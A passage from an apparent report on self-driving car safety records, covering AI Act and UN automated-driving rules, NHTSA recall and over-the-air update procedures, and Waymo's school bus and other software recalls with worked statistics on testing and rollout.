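- The definition of a safety component is narrower. Components whose failure would endanger people still count, so the change shouldn't exclude a pedestrian detector that controls the brakes.

Even companies with a direct duty still have little technical guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the supporting standards. By then they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

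### UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations has drafted rules specifically for self-driving cars, which its vehicle standards forum approved on 24 June 2026. The regulation that governs vehicle approval, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

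The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement that the US never joined, so it won't govern Waymo's American cars. The forum also prepared a parallel global technical regulation under another agreement, which the US did join. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists its main requirements: a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and validation in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. An American delegate said the US would publish the draft for public comment.

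Neither UN News nor GlobalAutoRegs mentions a duty to keep annotation rules or records of training labels. A safety case could well include them, but an approval authority would need to know what to ask for. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop such systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group has since drafted a document that lists "insufficient documentation and traceability" as one of seven risks present throughout a system's life.

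Carmakers and suppliers accept at least part of this. In April 2026, their trade associations sent the group a list of 14 risks, including some in how companies specify and manage data (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). The UN plans further amendments to both regulations, which may add more detailed requirements. The deadline for final drafts is January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Cost, retraining and trade secrets

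Keeping records costs money. Suppose a hypothetical project needs 200 annotation requirements, and each takes two hours to write and agree on. That is 400 hours of work before labelling starts. But if one ambiguous rule leaves a million boxes in need of correction, at 10 seconds each, fixing them takes nearly 2,800 hours. A small research dataset may never need such a correction, so a datasheet and a few pages of rules could be enough, while a company with a large fleet has much less reason to leave out the details.

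Weekly retraining can make it hard to keep documents up to date, but this is less of a problem for annotation rules, which usually change less often than the model. A company that retrains every week and revises its rules four times a year produces 52 models but only four versions of the manual. Training software can automatically save the data and rule versions, ignore regions and detection thresholds with each model. People still have to write down the reasons, but only when they change something.

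Safety cases are harder to keep current. Models with equal test scores can behave differently, so old test results are weak evidence about a retrained model. A company can rerun thousands of simulated tests every week, but it can't easily repeat 3,000 trials with dummies on a closed course. It would have to decide which changes are large enough to need new trials, and it should record that decision too.

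Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable objection to full publication. An annotation manual can reveal what a company's sensors can detect and which situations its cars find difficult. A public list of damage scores might help people obstruct cars deliberately. But regulators can inspect records that competitors never see. Where the AI Act requires an outside assessment, it gives assessors the access they need to training and test data. They can examine the trained model only if other methods have failed, and trade secret law still applies.

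A company could also publish its class list without releasing its recordings or its model. Wheelchair users would then at least know whether the list includes them.

### Whether records make systems safer

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may produce the documentation without making their vehicles any safer. A team can fill in a datasheet after the decisions are made, or write a requirement and never check it. If Waymo's specification for maps near utility poles already existed before the Phoenix crash, having it in writing wasn't enough to prevent the crash.

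There is little direct evidence that documentation improves perception models or catches their faults. The study of public datasets measured how complete the documentation was but did not measure how well the resulting models worked. Peng and colleagues matched their template to known problems without testing it on annotators. SMIRK is evidence that engineers can write a complete safety case for a simulated component, but not that the safety case prevented any crashes.

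The indirect evidence is somewhat better. Barzamini and colleagues learned from their written description of pedestrians that they needed images of wheelchair users, and adding these improved their detector. Cruise's records also helped its engineers trace the bus crash to a software release, though only after the crash.

A fair trial would have two annotation teams label the same recordings, one with its usual manual and the other with the template. Researchers could train the same detector on each set of labels, compare which people each version misses, and count the hours each team spent.

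## How recalls and over-the-air fixes work

A US company that discovers a fault in cars already on the road has to repair them, and may also have to report the fault to NHTSA in a recall. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually new software rather than a workshop repair, and every car may already have it when the company files its report.

### Which faults count, and when to report them

A manufacturer has to recall vehicles or equipment that don't meet a federal safety standard or that have a safety defect. Federal law ties a safety defect to an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident, so a recall can be required even if nobody has been hurt.

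All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so Waymo states in its recall reports that 100% of the affected vehicles have the defect, even though few ever met the situation that triggered it. It is difficult to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. Waymo has discussed with NHTSA how to compare its cars' risks with other risks on the road. Before Waymo recalled its software over school buses, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally.

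The comparison with human drivers is relevant because an illegal pass is no more dangerous when software makes it than when a person does. But if that comparison alone decided whether a fault needed fixing, a company could leave any fault in place, even one that was cheap to fix, as long as people made the same mistake more often. Waymo did recall the software, but it didn't state in its report how much the comparison affected that decision.

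Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), gives a company five working days to report a defect, but it isn't always clear when the five days begin. An older copy of the regulations counts from when the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a defect is related to safety. In a letter to Tesla about the duty, NHTSA (2021) counted from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, which means a company can't delay the start by postponing a board vote.

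Waymo's Safety Board decided on Friday 24 April 2026 to issue the flood recall, and NHTSA dates Waymo's report 1 May, five working days later. For the recall over gates and chains, the board decided on 1 May 2025, and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) dates the report 12 May, seven working days later. NHTSA raises no objection in the letter. By then, all the cars had been running the repaired software for over four months, so if Waymo should have recognised the defect when it wrote the fix, the delay was much longer than seven working days.

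### The report and the remedy

A Part 573 report identifies the manufacturer and the product, estimates how many units are affected, and describes the defect and its risk. It also includes a chronology and describes the remedy. The manufacturer can file the basic facts within the five days and add the rest later.

The first version of a recall filing can therefore be nearly useless to a reader who wants to understand the fault. Waymo first reported its construction zone recall on 12 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). In a version dated 17 June, also published by NHTSA, Waymo promised "software improvements" and said it would update the filing after deploying a remedy, although it had begun installing the software the day before. Only the 2 July version explains what the software changed.

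The remedy must be free to the owner, and the manufacturer may repair the product, replace it or refund its price. A manufacturer can't sell a product with a reported defect until it has remedied the defect. Waymo's recalls cover equipment, not whole cars. In the gates case, the recalled product was its driving software before the release of 7 November 2024.

When a company recalls ordinary cars, it mails the owners a letter and must send NHTSA a draft at least five days beforehand. It must then send NHTSA regular progress reports, the first eight of them quarterly. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so it has no other owners to notify, and its passengers get no letter. The public report is therefore the main way for anyone outside Waymo and NHTSA to learn what went wrong.

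The duty to report depends on the defect, so it applies whether or not the fix is installed over the air. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) says that Waymo's engineers reportedly installed the utility pole fix in person at the company's own shop. The filing doesn't include the installation method for the same reason.

### The update that Tesla didn't report

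In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update to help Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. Autopilot would then alert the driver and change the car's speed. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and Tesla hadn't filed a recall.

In a letter dated 12 October and posted online the next day, NHTSA told Tesla that a company must file a recall notice whenever it uses an over-the-air update to reduce the danger from a safety defect (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*, 2021).

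If calling an update a new feature were enough, a company could avoid most software recalls, because almost any repair to a perception system enables it to recognise something new. For example, a company that updates its system to recognise emergency lights could argue that it had added a feature, not repaired a defect, because the system was never designed to recognise them.

NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that would help show whether the update was a remedy. It requested a chronology of the investigations behind the update and a list of the incidents that motivated it. For each crash under investigation, it also asked for Tesla's assessment of whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. If the updated cars would have slowed in time, the update looks like a remedy. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons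 were.

Tesla had until 1 November to answer NHTSA's letter. It faced fines of up to $22,992 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $115 million, if it did not respond fully. NHTSA did not conclude in the letter that Autopilot was defective, so the letter is better evidence of how the agency interprets the law than of a violation by Tesla.

### From a crash to a new release

Software repairs can start reaching cars within days of a crash. Waymo began installing its fix for towed vehicles nine days after two of its cars hit a pickup being towed in Phoenix, and its fix for utility poles eight days after one of its cars hit a pole in an alley.

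Engineers usually begin by replaying the recorded sensor data to find the earliest stage at which the software's output was wrong. A single recording isn't always enough to identify the fault. Waymo found its school bus fault in October 2025, several weeks after the first known case, while analysing why its cars were passing stopped buses more often.

They then choose what to change. The options differ in how quickly they work and in what else they can break. A fault that a software change introduces into behaviour that used to be correct is a regression, and maps and operating limits can have similar side effects:

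| What changes | Example of a fix | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Add labelled images of gates and retrain | The model gets worse at recognising other thin objects |
| Rule or weight | Raise the damage score for poles | The car brakes or swerves for harmless plastic posts |
| Map | Add a hard road edge beside a pole | The car can no longer pull over there and blocks an alley |
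| Operating limits | Keep cars off freeways | The cars drive more miles on streets with pedestrians |

Retraining is the hardest of these to check, because it can alter the model's answer for any object. Suppose a detector passes 990 of 1,000 recorded tests, and a retrained version passes 994. The new version may have corrected four failures and introduced none, or corrected nine and introduced five. Both would produce the same score, so engineers have to compare the versions test by test. The higher score would not justify releasing the update if, for example, the new version failed to detect a child in the road that the old one had detected.

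A rule change is easier to read but can still affect cases its programmers didn't anticipate. Operating limits are the safest choice for an urgent problem because the driving software stays the same, but they remove part of the service and can't help with hazards outside the restricted times and places.

Engineers then validate the new software by running it on the original incident and on a library of other situations, in simulation and on test tracks. They can also run it in "shadow mode", where it computes what it would do in a moving car but doesn't control the car. NHTSA asked Tesla for the dates of any shadow-mode releases of its emergency light update. Waymo called its utility pole software "fully-validated" and said that the school bus fix followed "successful validation", but it didn't disclose the tests or the criteria for passing them.

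Staged release is the last protection before the whole fleet gets the update. The company installs the update on a few cars, watches them, and then extends it to the rest. To see how much this helps, suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and an update introduces a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles.

| Release | Miles per day with the new software | Expected events per day | Chance of at least one event in 3 days |
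|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the fleet | 22,500 | 0.225 | 49% |
| Whole fleet | 450,000 | 4.5 | Over 99.9% |

A three-day trial on 5% of the fleet would miss this fault about half the time. The trial would have to run for about 13 days to have a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once, and someone would still have to recognise the event as a new fault.

Waiting also leaves existing faults in cars for longer. If the update repairs an old fault that is just as frequent, the 95% of cars without the update will have about 57 more events during those 13 days. The best release speed therefore depends on whether engineers are more worried about the known fault or new ones the update might add.

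### How an update made cars pass school buses

The behaviour behind Waymo's school bus recall was clearly a regression, because the company traced it to a particular release. The report NHTSA published explains how two parts of the software combined to produce the behaviour.

Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car could move on if its software classified it as being in the way of one. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

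The regression could have happened without a programming error in either part. Engineers test a prediction method by comparing its predictions with what road users did, and the new method may well have scored better than the old one. To catch the regression, they would have had to test the complete system beside a stopped school bus and require the car to stay there until the bus's lights went off and its stop arm folded in. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it had such a test.

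The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, but police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which oversees urgent safety fixes, decided to issue the fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November.

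The last citation therefore came during the rollout. The report doesn't specify whether that car had already received the fix.

Waymo responded to the regression by changing the software's priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. Going back to the software from before 20 August would have removed the regression, but also every improvement made since. The report doesn't mention any change to the new prediction method. If Waymo kept it, other features that rely on the same predictions may also be behaving differently from before.

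### Waymo's filings compared

In Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026, the fix, the recall decision and any restriction on driving came in widely different orders. Rivers and Claims Journal, the sources for the 2026 closed-lane and traffic control recalls, give filing or event dates but not the date of the board's decision.

| Case | First known event | Fix deployed | Decision to recall | Vehicles | Kind of change |
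|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 Dec 2023 | 20 Dec 2023 to 12 Jan 2024 | 7 Feb 2024 | 444 | Software |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | Software 29 May to 3 June 2024, map by 6 June | 5 June 2024 | 672 | Software and map |
| Gates and chains | 4 Dec 2022 | 7 Nov to 26 Dec 2024 | 1 May 2025 | 1,212 | Software |
| School buses | 22 Sept 2025 | 5 to 17 Nov 2025 | 2 Dec 2025 | 3,067 | Software |
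| Flooded roads | 20 Apr 2026 | Interim restriction only, 20 Apr 2026 | 24 Apr 2026 | 3,791 | Operating limits and map |
| Construction zones | 11 Apr 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026, after freeway restrictions | 8 June 2026 | 3,871 | Operating limits, then software and operations |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Interim restriction only, November 2026 | Filed 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Operating limits |
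| Police directing traffic | Not in the news reports | Completed 6 Nov 2026 | Filed 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Software |

Waymo finished the repair 26 days before it decided on a recall in the pickup case, 15 days before in the school bus case and 126 days before in the gate case. In the utility pole case, all the cars had the new software two days before the decision, but some may not have had the new map until the day after it. The report published by NHTSA gives 4 June, when Waymo completed the new map, as the end of the recalled system's production period.

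Repairing cars before the recall paperwork is done protects road users sooner, but it makes the recall decision look like a formality. In the report published by NHTSA, Waymo wrote that it was recalling the software in the gates case "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

The discussions with NHTSA may also have affected the timing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company told the agency about the two pickup collisions within four days and discussed them on four later dates, while still describing the situation as exceptionally rare. It decided to issue the recall on the day of the last discussion. The filing misprints the year as 2023.

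For the flood recall, Waymo instead began by restricting where and when its cars could drive, on the day of the incident. It decided on the recall four days later, without a final remedy, and NHTSA published the recall report in May. Waymo also started with restrictions in the construction-zone recall, in April and again in May. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall a week later, and every driverless car had the software by the end of the month.

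One explanation is that these faults were harder to fix. A restriction protected people while the engineers worked, but it also meant that Waymo announced a recall without a repair. The company has not said why it changed the order, and two cases are too few to show that it has a new policy.

The field "Description of the cause" is blank in the reports on school buses, construction zones and flooding. In the three earlier reports, Waymo marked it as not reported. Waymo explains the school bus regression in detail under the description of the defect, so a blank field doesn't always mean that the explanation is missing. But in the construction zone report published by NHTSA, the description doesn't make clear whether recognition, priority or both were at fault.

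On the form, the manufacturer also describes how the repaired product differs from the recalled one. In the recall concerning gates and chains, Waymo wrote only that the remedy "includes a new software update". The public report doesn't show whether Waymo labelled thousands of chains and retrained a model, changed a filter or altered a damage score. A mistake in the annotation rules could therefore lead to a recall without appearing in the report.

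### A rolling stop that worked as designed

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its engineers had deliberately allowed "Full Self-Driving Beta", a driver-assistance system, to roll through all-way stops without halting. According to Tesla's recall report, this could happen only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was moving below 5.6 mph, and every road entering the intersection had a detected speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have enough visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

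Drivers with access to the beta could already see that its "Assertive" setting might perform rolling stops. The recall report also made the thresholds public. One of them, 5.6 mph, is 9 km/h, so somebody probably picked a round number in metric units.

The rolling-stop rule broke traffic law, although it had some merit, since many people roll through empty intersections and a car that stops completely may surprise the driver behind. Its safety also depended on the perception system detecting anyone nearby. If a detector misses children more often than adults, as the public detectors in earlier sections do, the car will also roll more often when the person at the corner is a child.

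Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the rolling-stop function, and disabled it with an over-the-air update. The engineers didn't have to diagnose or retrain anything, because the software had worked as designed. The case shows that a deliberate design decision can count as a defect if the regulator considers it unsafe. The recall report also disclosed that the speed limits of the crossing roads mattered. An outsider who had only watched the cars could have guessed that they rolled at low speed, but not that this condition applied.

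### Why so much stays confidential

Companies give NHTSA more information than the public sees. NHTSA's letter to Tesla describes the usual procedure, in which a company marks material as confidential, explains why it should be kept confidential, and supplies a redacted version. A company can also withhold legally privileged material if it lists each document and gives the reason.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, and it publishes the data. In the files available in early 2026, Tesla had redacted the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin as confidential business information, while Waymo's accounts were readable. The remaining fields included the date, the type of object hit and the car's speed. Readers couldn't tell from these whether a Tesla had failed to detect a stationary object or another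 driver had pushed the car into it.

Tesla had to write these undisclosed accounts for NHTSA, so publishing them wouldn't require any new records. But it might reveal something about how the software works, and a short account can make a company look responsible for a crash it could not have avoided.

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies to look for other reasons why companies don't share safety data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. Datasets of dangerous situations are expensive to build and contain much of what a company has learned about making its cars safer, so even teams within the same company could be reluctant to share them.

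This group is small, and employees who build datasets don't necessarily decide what a company's lawyers send to NHTSA. But their reasoning fits the way companies treat labels. A list of rare situations with the correct answer for each is valuable training data for a competitor, but it is also what an outsider would need to check whether a car had learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair. A company could reduce this conflict by publishing descriptions of the situations it tests, without the recordings or the labels.

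### Approval before release

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't normally need NHTSA's permission to send an update. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in general, have more control over updates before manufacturers send them. The EU has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Neither this regulation nor the draft UN regulation on automated driving applies in the US.

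Under Regulation 156, a carmaker needs a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. An approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must assess and record whether the change will affect any approved system, any other system needed for safe driving, or the vehicle's functions. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it.

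If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. Inspectors can use identification numbers to match the software in a vehicle to the version the authority approved.

These duties could help with a case like the school buses. An engineer who had to record every function affected by a new prediction method might have listed the features for priority vehicles and tested them together. But somebody has to recognise the connection, and a carmaker can honestly record that it expects no effect and still cause a regression. The regulation also does not specifically require a record of changes to class lists or annotation rules, so an update trained on new labels may have a version number but no public explanation of what the labels changed.

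In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules on connected cars in a joint notice. Carmakers must file details of an over-the-air update with the authorities before releasing it, and updates that fix defects fall under the recall rules. In August 2025, the agencies published a draft that would also forbid carmakers from using updates to conceal defects.

In September, Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also makes cars, recalled 116,887 of its SU7 electric cars because their highway driver assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations. The remedy was an over-the-air update. That March, three people had died when an SU7 crashed at a highway construction site shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in use.

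The stated defect is even broader than Waymo's "and/or" for construction zones. Failing to recognise a barrier and recognising it but warning too late are different faults, and an owner can't tell from the notice which one the update repaired. China's process has the advantage over the American system of giving regulators information before a release, but it doesn't guarantee that the public learns more afterwards.

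### Fast repair and early release

The best argument for over-the-air repair is that it reaches cars a workshop recall would miss, since many owners of ordinary cars never bring them in for repair. Waymo repaired all 3,067 cars in its school bus recall within 12 days, and it could impose its flood restriction on 3,791 cars in one day. A fault found in Phoenix can be fixed in San Francisco cars before they encounter the same situation.

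Easy repair could also make it cheaper to release faulty software. If a recall requires millions of letters and workshop visits, a manufacturer has a strong financial reason to test thoroughly. Waymo has no owners to notify, and The Drive reported that after the utility pole recall, a Waymo spokesperson told the press that the recall did not affect current operations. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman complains that a crash had to reveal the low damage score. That complaint reflects the same problem, because the repair was quick but review and testing should have made it unnecessary.

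Some faults will escape any reasonable amount of testing. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving depends on social behaviour as well as rules, and that companies will have to solve unusual situations as they arise. One of Hogan's examples is a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to pass one in November 2026, and according to Rivers it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

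That argument works better for some faults than for others. Rolling roadblocks are a routine police tactic in California, so a company that drives on freeways there could write a requirement for them without waiting for an incident. It could do the same for an officer who disappears behind a van while directing traffic. A pickup towed backwards at an angle is a much better example of something engineers might reasonably first learn about on the road.

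Recall filings alone can't show whether easy repair leads companies to release software too early. They list the faults that testing missed but not the ones it caught, and there is no comparable fleet whose software can't be updated. A rise in recalls could also have other causes, since Waymo's fleet grew and NHTSA's scrutiny may have changed. Better evidence would be the number of regressions in each release and how the company found each one. If a growing share came to light through crashes and police citations, the company's testing would probably be becoming less adequate.

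A fault can also lead a regulator to restrict a company's service. California's vehicle regulator banned Waymo from freeways, calling its "recurring incursions" into active construction zones an imminent hazard, as Rivers reports. Losing part of its service for weeks gives a company a stronger reason to test than filing a form does, but the incentive is crude if the company can't yet tell which of its software's decisions caused the problem.

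A fault discovered late affects other people more often when the fleet is larger. Suppose a fault occurs once every million miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and the company needs three weeks to repair it. During the repair, the fault would occur about 1.4 times with the 444 cars in Waymo's pickup recall, and about 14 times with the 4,488 cars in the recalls of November 2026. Engineers would probably discover the fault sooner in the larger fleet, but they would need to finish the repair in about two days to keep the number of occurrences as low as in the smaller one.

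## Whether software fixes work: school buses and Tesla Autopilot

Waymo finished installing its school bus fix on 17 November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

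The fix targeted one cause, the regression in the 20 August 2025 release that led the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way. Waymo says in the report on recall 25E-084, published by NHTSA, that the release with the fix also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses. It doesn't list them, so outsiders can't attribute any change in the number of violations to one of them.

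### Violations before and after the fix

Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But the rollout only began that day. On 20 November, the district's general counsel counted five violations since the letter and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, so these violations are weak evidence that the fix failed.

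Four days later, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days after the email. The recall report's chronology doesn't mention the email, so someone who read only the report could think the decision came purely from the company's own analysis.

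Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools. A suspension would have removed about eight hours of service a day in Austin, including both rush hours, but it would have kept the cars away from nearly all loading school buses while engineers checked the fix. Waymo accepted this kind of restriction in April 2026, when it kept its cars off roads at risk of flooding on the day of the first incident.

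The violations continued in Austin, and the available counts differ in what they include:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it ties to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations from August to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations from August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
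| Atlanta schools | Violations from May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |

The Atlanta figure comes from Education Week (2026), which gives 23 for Austin rather than 24. If the district's list was complete on 20 November, the five violations it added by mid-January all involved cars with the fix.

Austin had recorded 14 violations before Waymo's letter of 5 November, but Waymo attributes only 12 citations from the whole autumn to the fault. The district seems to have issued a citation for each violation, since The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes its spokesperson on a 20th citation as of 1 December. So some of the early violations probably had another cause. The Atlanta count also starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames.

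### Causes that the fix didn't cover

The event that led NHTSA to investigate may have had a different cause. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off. Waymo said the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to Korosec's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025).

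This is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm is on the left of the bus and the lights face forwards and backwards. It is less convincing for the rest, because the front lights should have come into view as the car crossed in front of the bus. The bus had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children within the driver's view. If annotators had labelled these bars, and developers had treated them as a sign that a bus was loading, the car would have had evidence of loading even from the side. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its class list includes them.

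| Incident or report | Apparent cause | Would the November fix help? |
|---|---|---|
| The recalled fault | Software decides that the waiting car is blocking a priority vehicle | Yes |
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | By Waymo's account, no view of the lights or stop sign | No |
| Austin, cars that didn't stop at all | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave the wrong answer | No |

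The third row comes from Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director. He told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop before approaching it. A car that treats the bus like a stop sign stops and then leaves, which fits the recalled fault. A car that never slowed would fall outside Waymo's definition of the defect, which covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping".

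NHTSA had used a broader definition. A week before Waymo filed its recall report, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) about every case in which a car passed a bus that was loading, about to load or finishing. A fix can remove every case under Waymo's definition and still leave many under NHTSA's. Waymo and NHTSA could then agree on what happened in each event but disagree about whether the fix worked.

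### A remote worker as annotator

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next:

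1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still extended, and the vehicle behind followed.

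Nobody crashed, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. The Waymo car therefore did no worse than the traffic around it, and it did better until step 5.

The remote worker was doing an annotator's job, choosing a label for a scene from a list of at least two options. Someone therefore had to decide what "active" means. Workers need a rule for amber lights, which warn that a bus is about to stop, for an extended stop arm whose lights are broken, and for a picture too blurred to judge. Waymo hasn't published its instructions to remote workers or disclosed whether they can answer "can't tell". The NTSB hasn't yet explained what this worker saw or why the answer was "No".

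Labels given on the road have fewer safeguards than training labels. Random mistakes in a training set partly average out across thousands of labels, and auditors may catch them before anyone trains a model. In Austin, one label led the car to drive past children within moments. Waymo could ask two workers instead of one, but both would see the same pictures and question, so they would often make the same mistake.

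The software also has to decide how much to trust the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's own perception system puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and that remote workers answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high for a car to drive on. If the software had started at 50%, a "No" would bring the chance down to 2%. A car that weighs the answer against its own evidence would keep waiting in the first case, but one that simply accepts the answer would drive on in both. The preliminary account doesn't cover how confident the software was or which method it used. Waiting can also be a mistake, because a car that overrules a correct "No" could block the road behind a parked bus.

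Even when the label is correct, whether the car must stop depends on state law. Texas requires oncoming drivers to stop on an undivided road like East Oltorf Street, while California would let them continue there because the road has at least two lanes in each direction. Somebody has to combine the label with the local law, and NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach varied by location.

NHTSA had asked about most of this six weeks before the incident. Its request covered what criteria remote workers use to let a car proceed, how Waymo changes the screens they work with, and how the software detects and classifies stopped school buses. The agency also asked for documents, which it defined to include drafts, instructions and "jottings". A request this broad is one of the few ways to find out whether a company never recorded a choice or recorded it but didn't disclose it.

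### Four hours in a car park

In early December 2025, the Austin district helped Waymo test its software in a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh provided a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", and that its performance had improved materially since the software update. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the session.

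Light patterns are hard to label because a single camera frame may not show a flashing light when it is lit. A strobe lit for a tenth of each second would be dark in about nine out of ten frames. If annotators label what each frame shows, they will label most pictures of an active school bus "lights off". If they label the state of the bus instead, they have to look at neighbouring frames, and the model needs several frames as well. Recordings from seven makes of bus would help with either rule, but engineers still have to choose which rule to use. Waymo hasn't disclosed how it labelled the Austin recordings or whether it used them for training, testing or both.

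The session was also too short to test for a rare fault. If each approach to a bus took two minutes, the two cars could have made about 240 approaches. With no failures in 240, engineers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1.25%. If the real rate were one in 1,000, the session would have had only a 21% chance of producing any failures. The test also used a parked bus in an empty car park, so it left out the traffic that led the software to infer that the car was holding somebody up.

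### How many miles without a citation

The citations allow a rough test of whether a fix worked. Waymo ties 12 citations to the fault over 50 days, and NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. This gives

12 / (50/7 × 2) = 12 / 14.3 ≈ 0.84 citations per million miles

An earlier section gave the rule that a record of N miles without an event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/N. The rule gives these distances for different claims about a fix:

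| Claim about the citation rate | Miles needed without a citation | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| It fell by at least half | 7 million | 3.6 weeks |
| It fell to a tenth or less | 36 million | 18 weeks |
| It fell to a hundredth or less | 357 million | 3.4 years |

A single citation along the way would raise the second distance from 36 to about 56 million miles.

Waymo called its fixes sufficient 18 days after finishing the rollout, when the fleet had driven about 5 million miles with the new software. Even a perfect record over that distance would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.58, which is roughly 30% below the earlier rate. Waymo may have had better evidence from simulations or its own logs, but the citations couldn't have supported the claim, especially since Austin had reported more violations by then.

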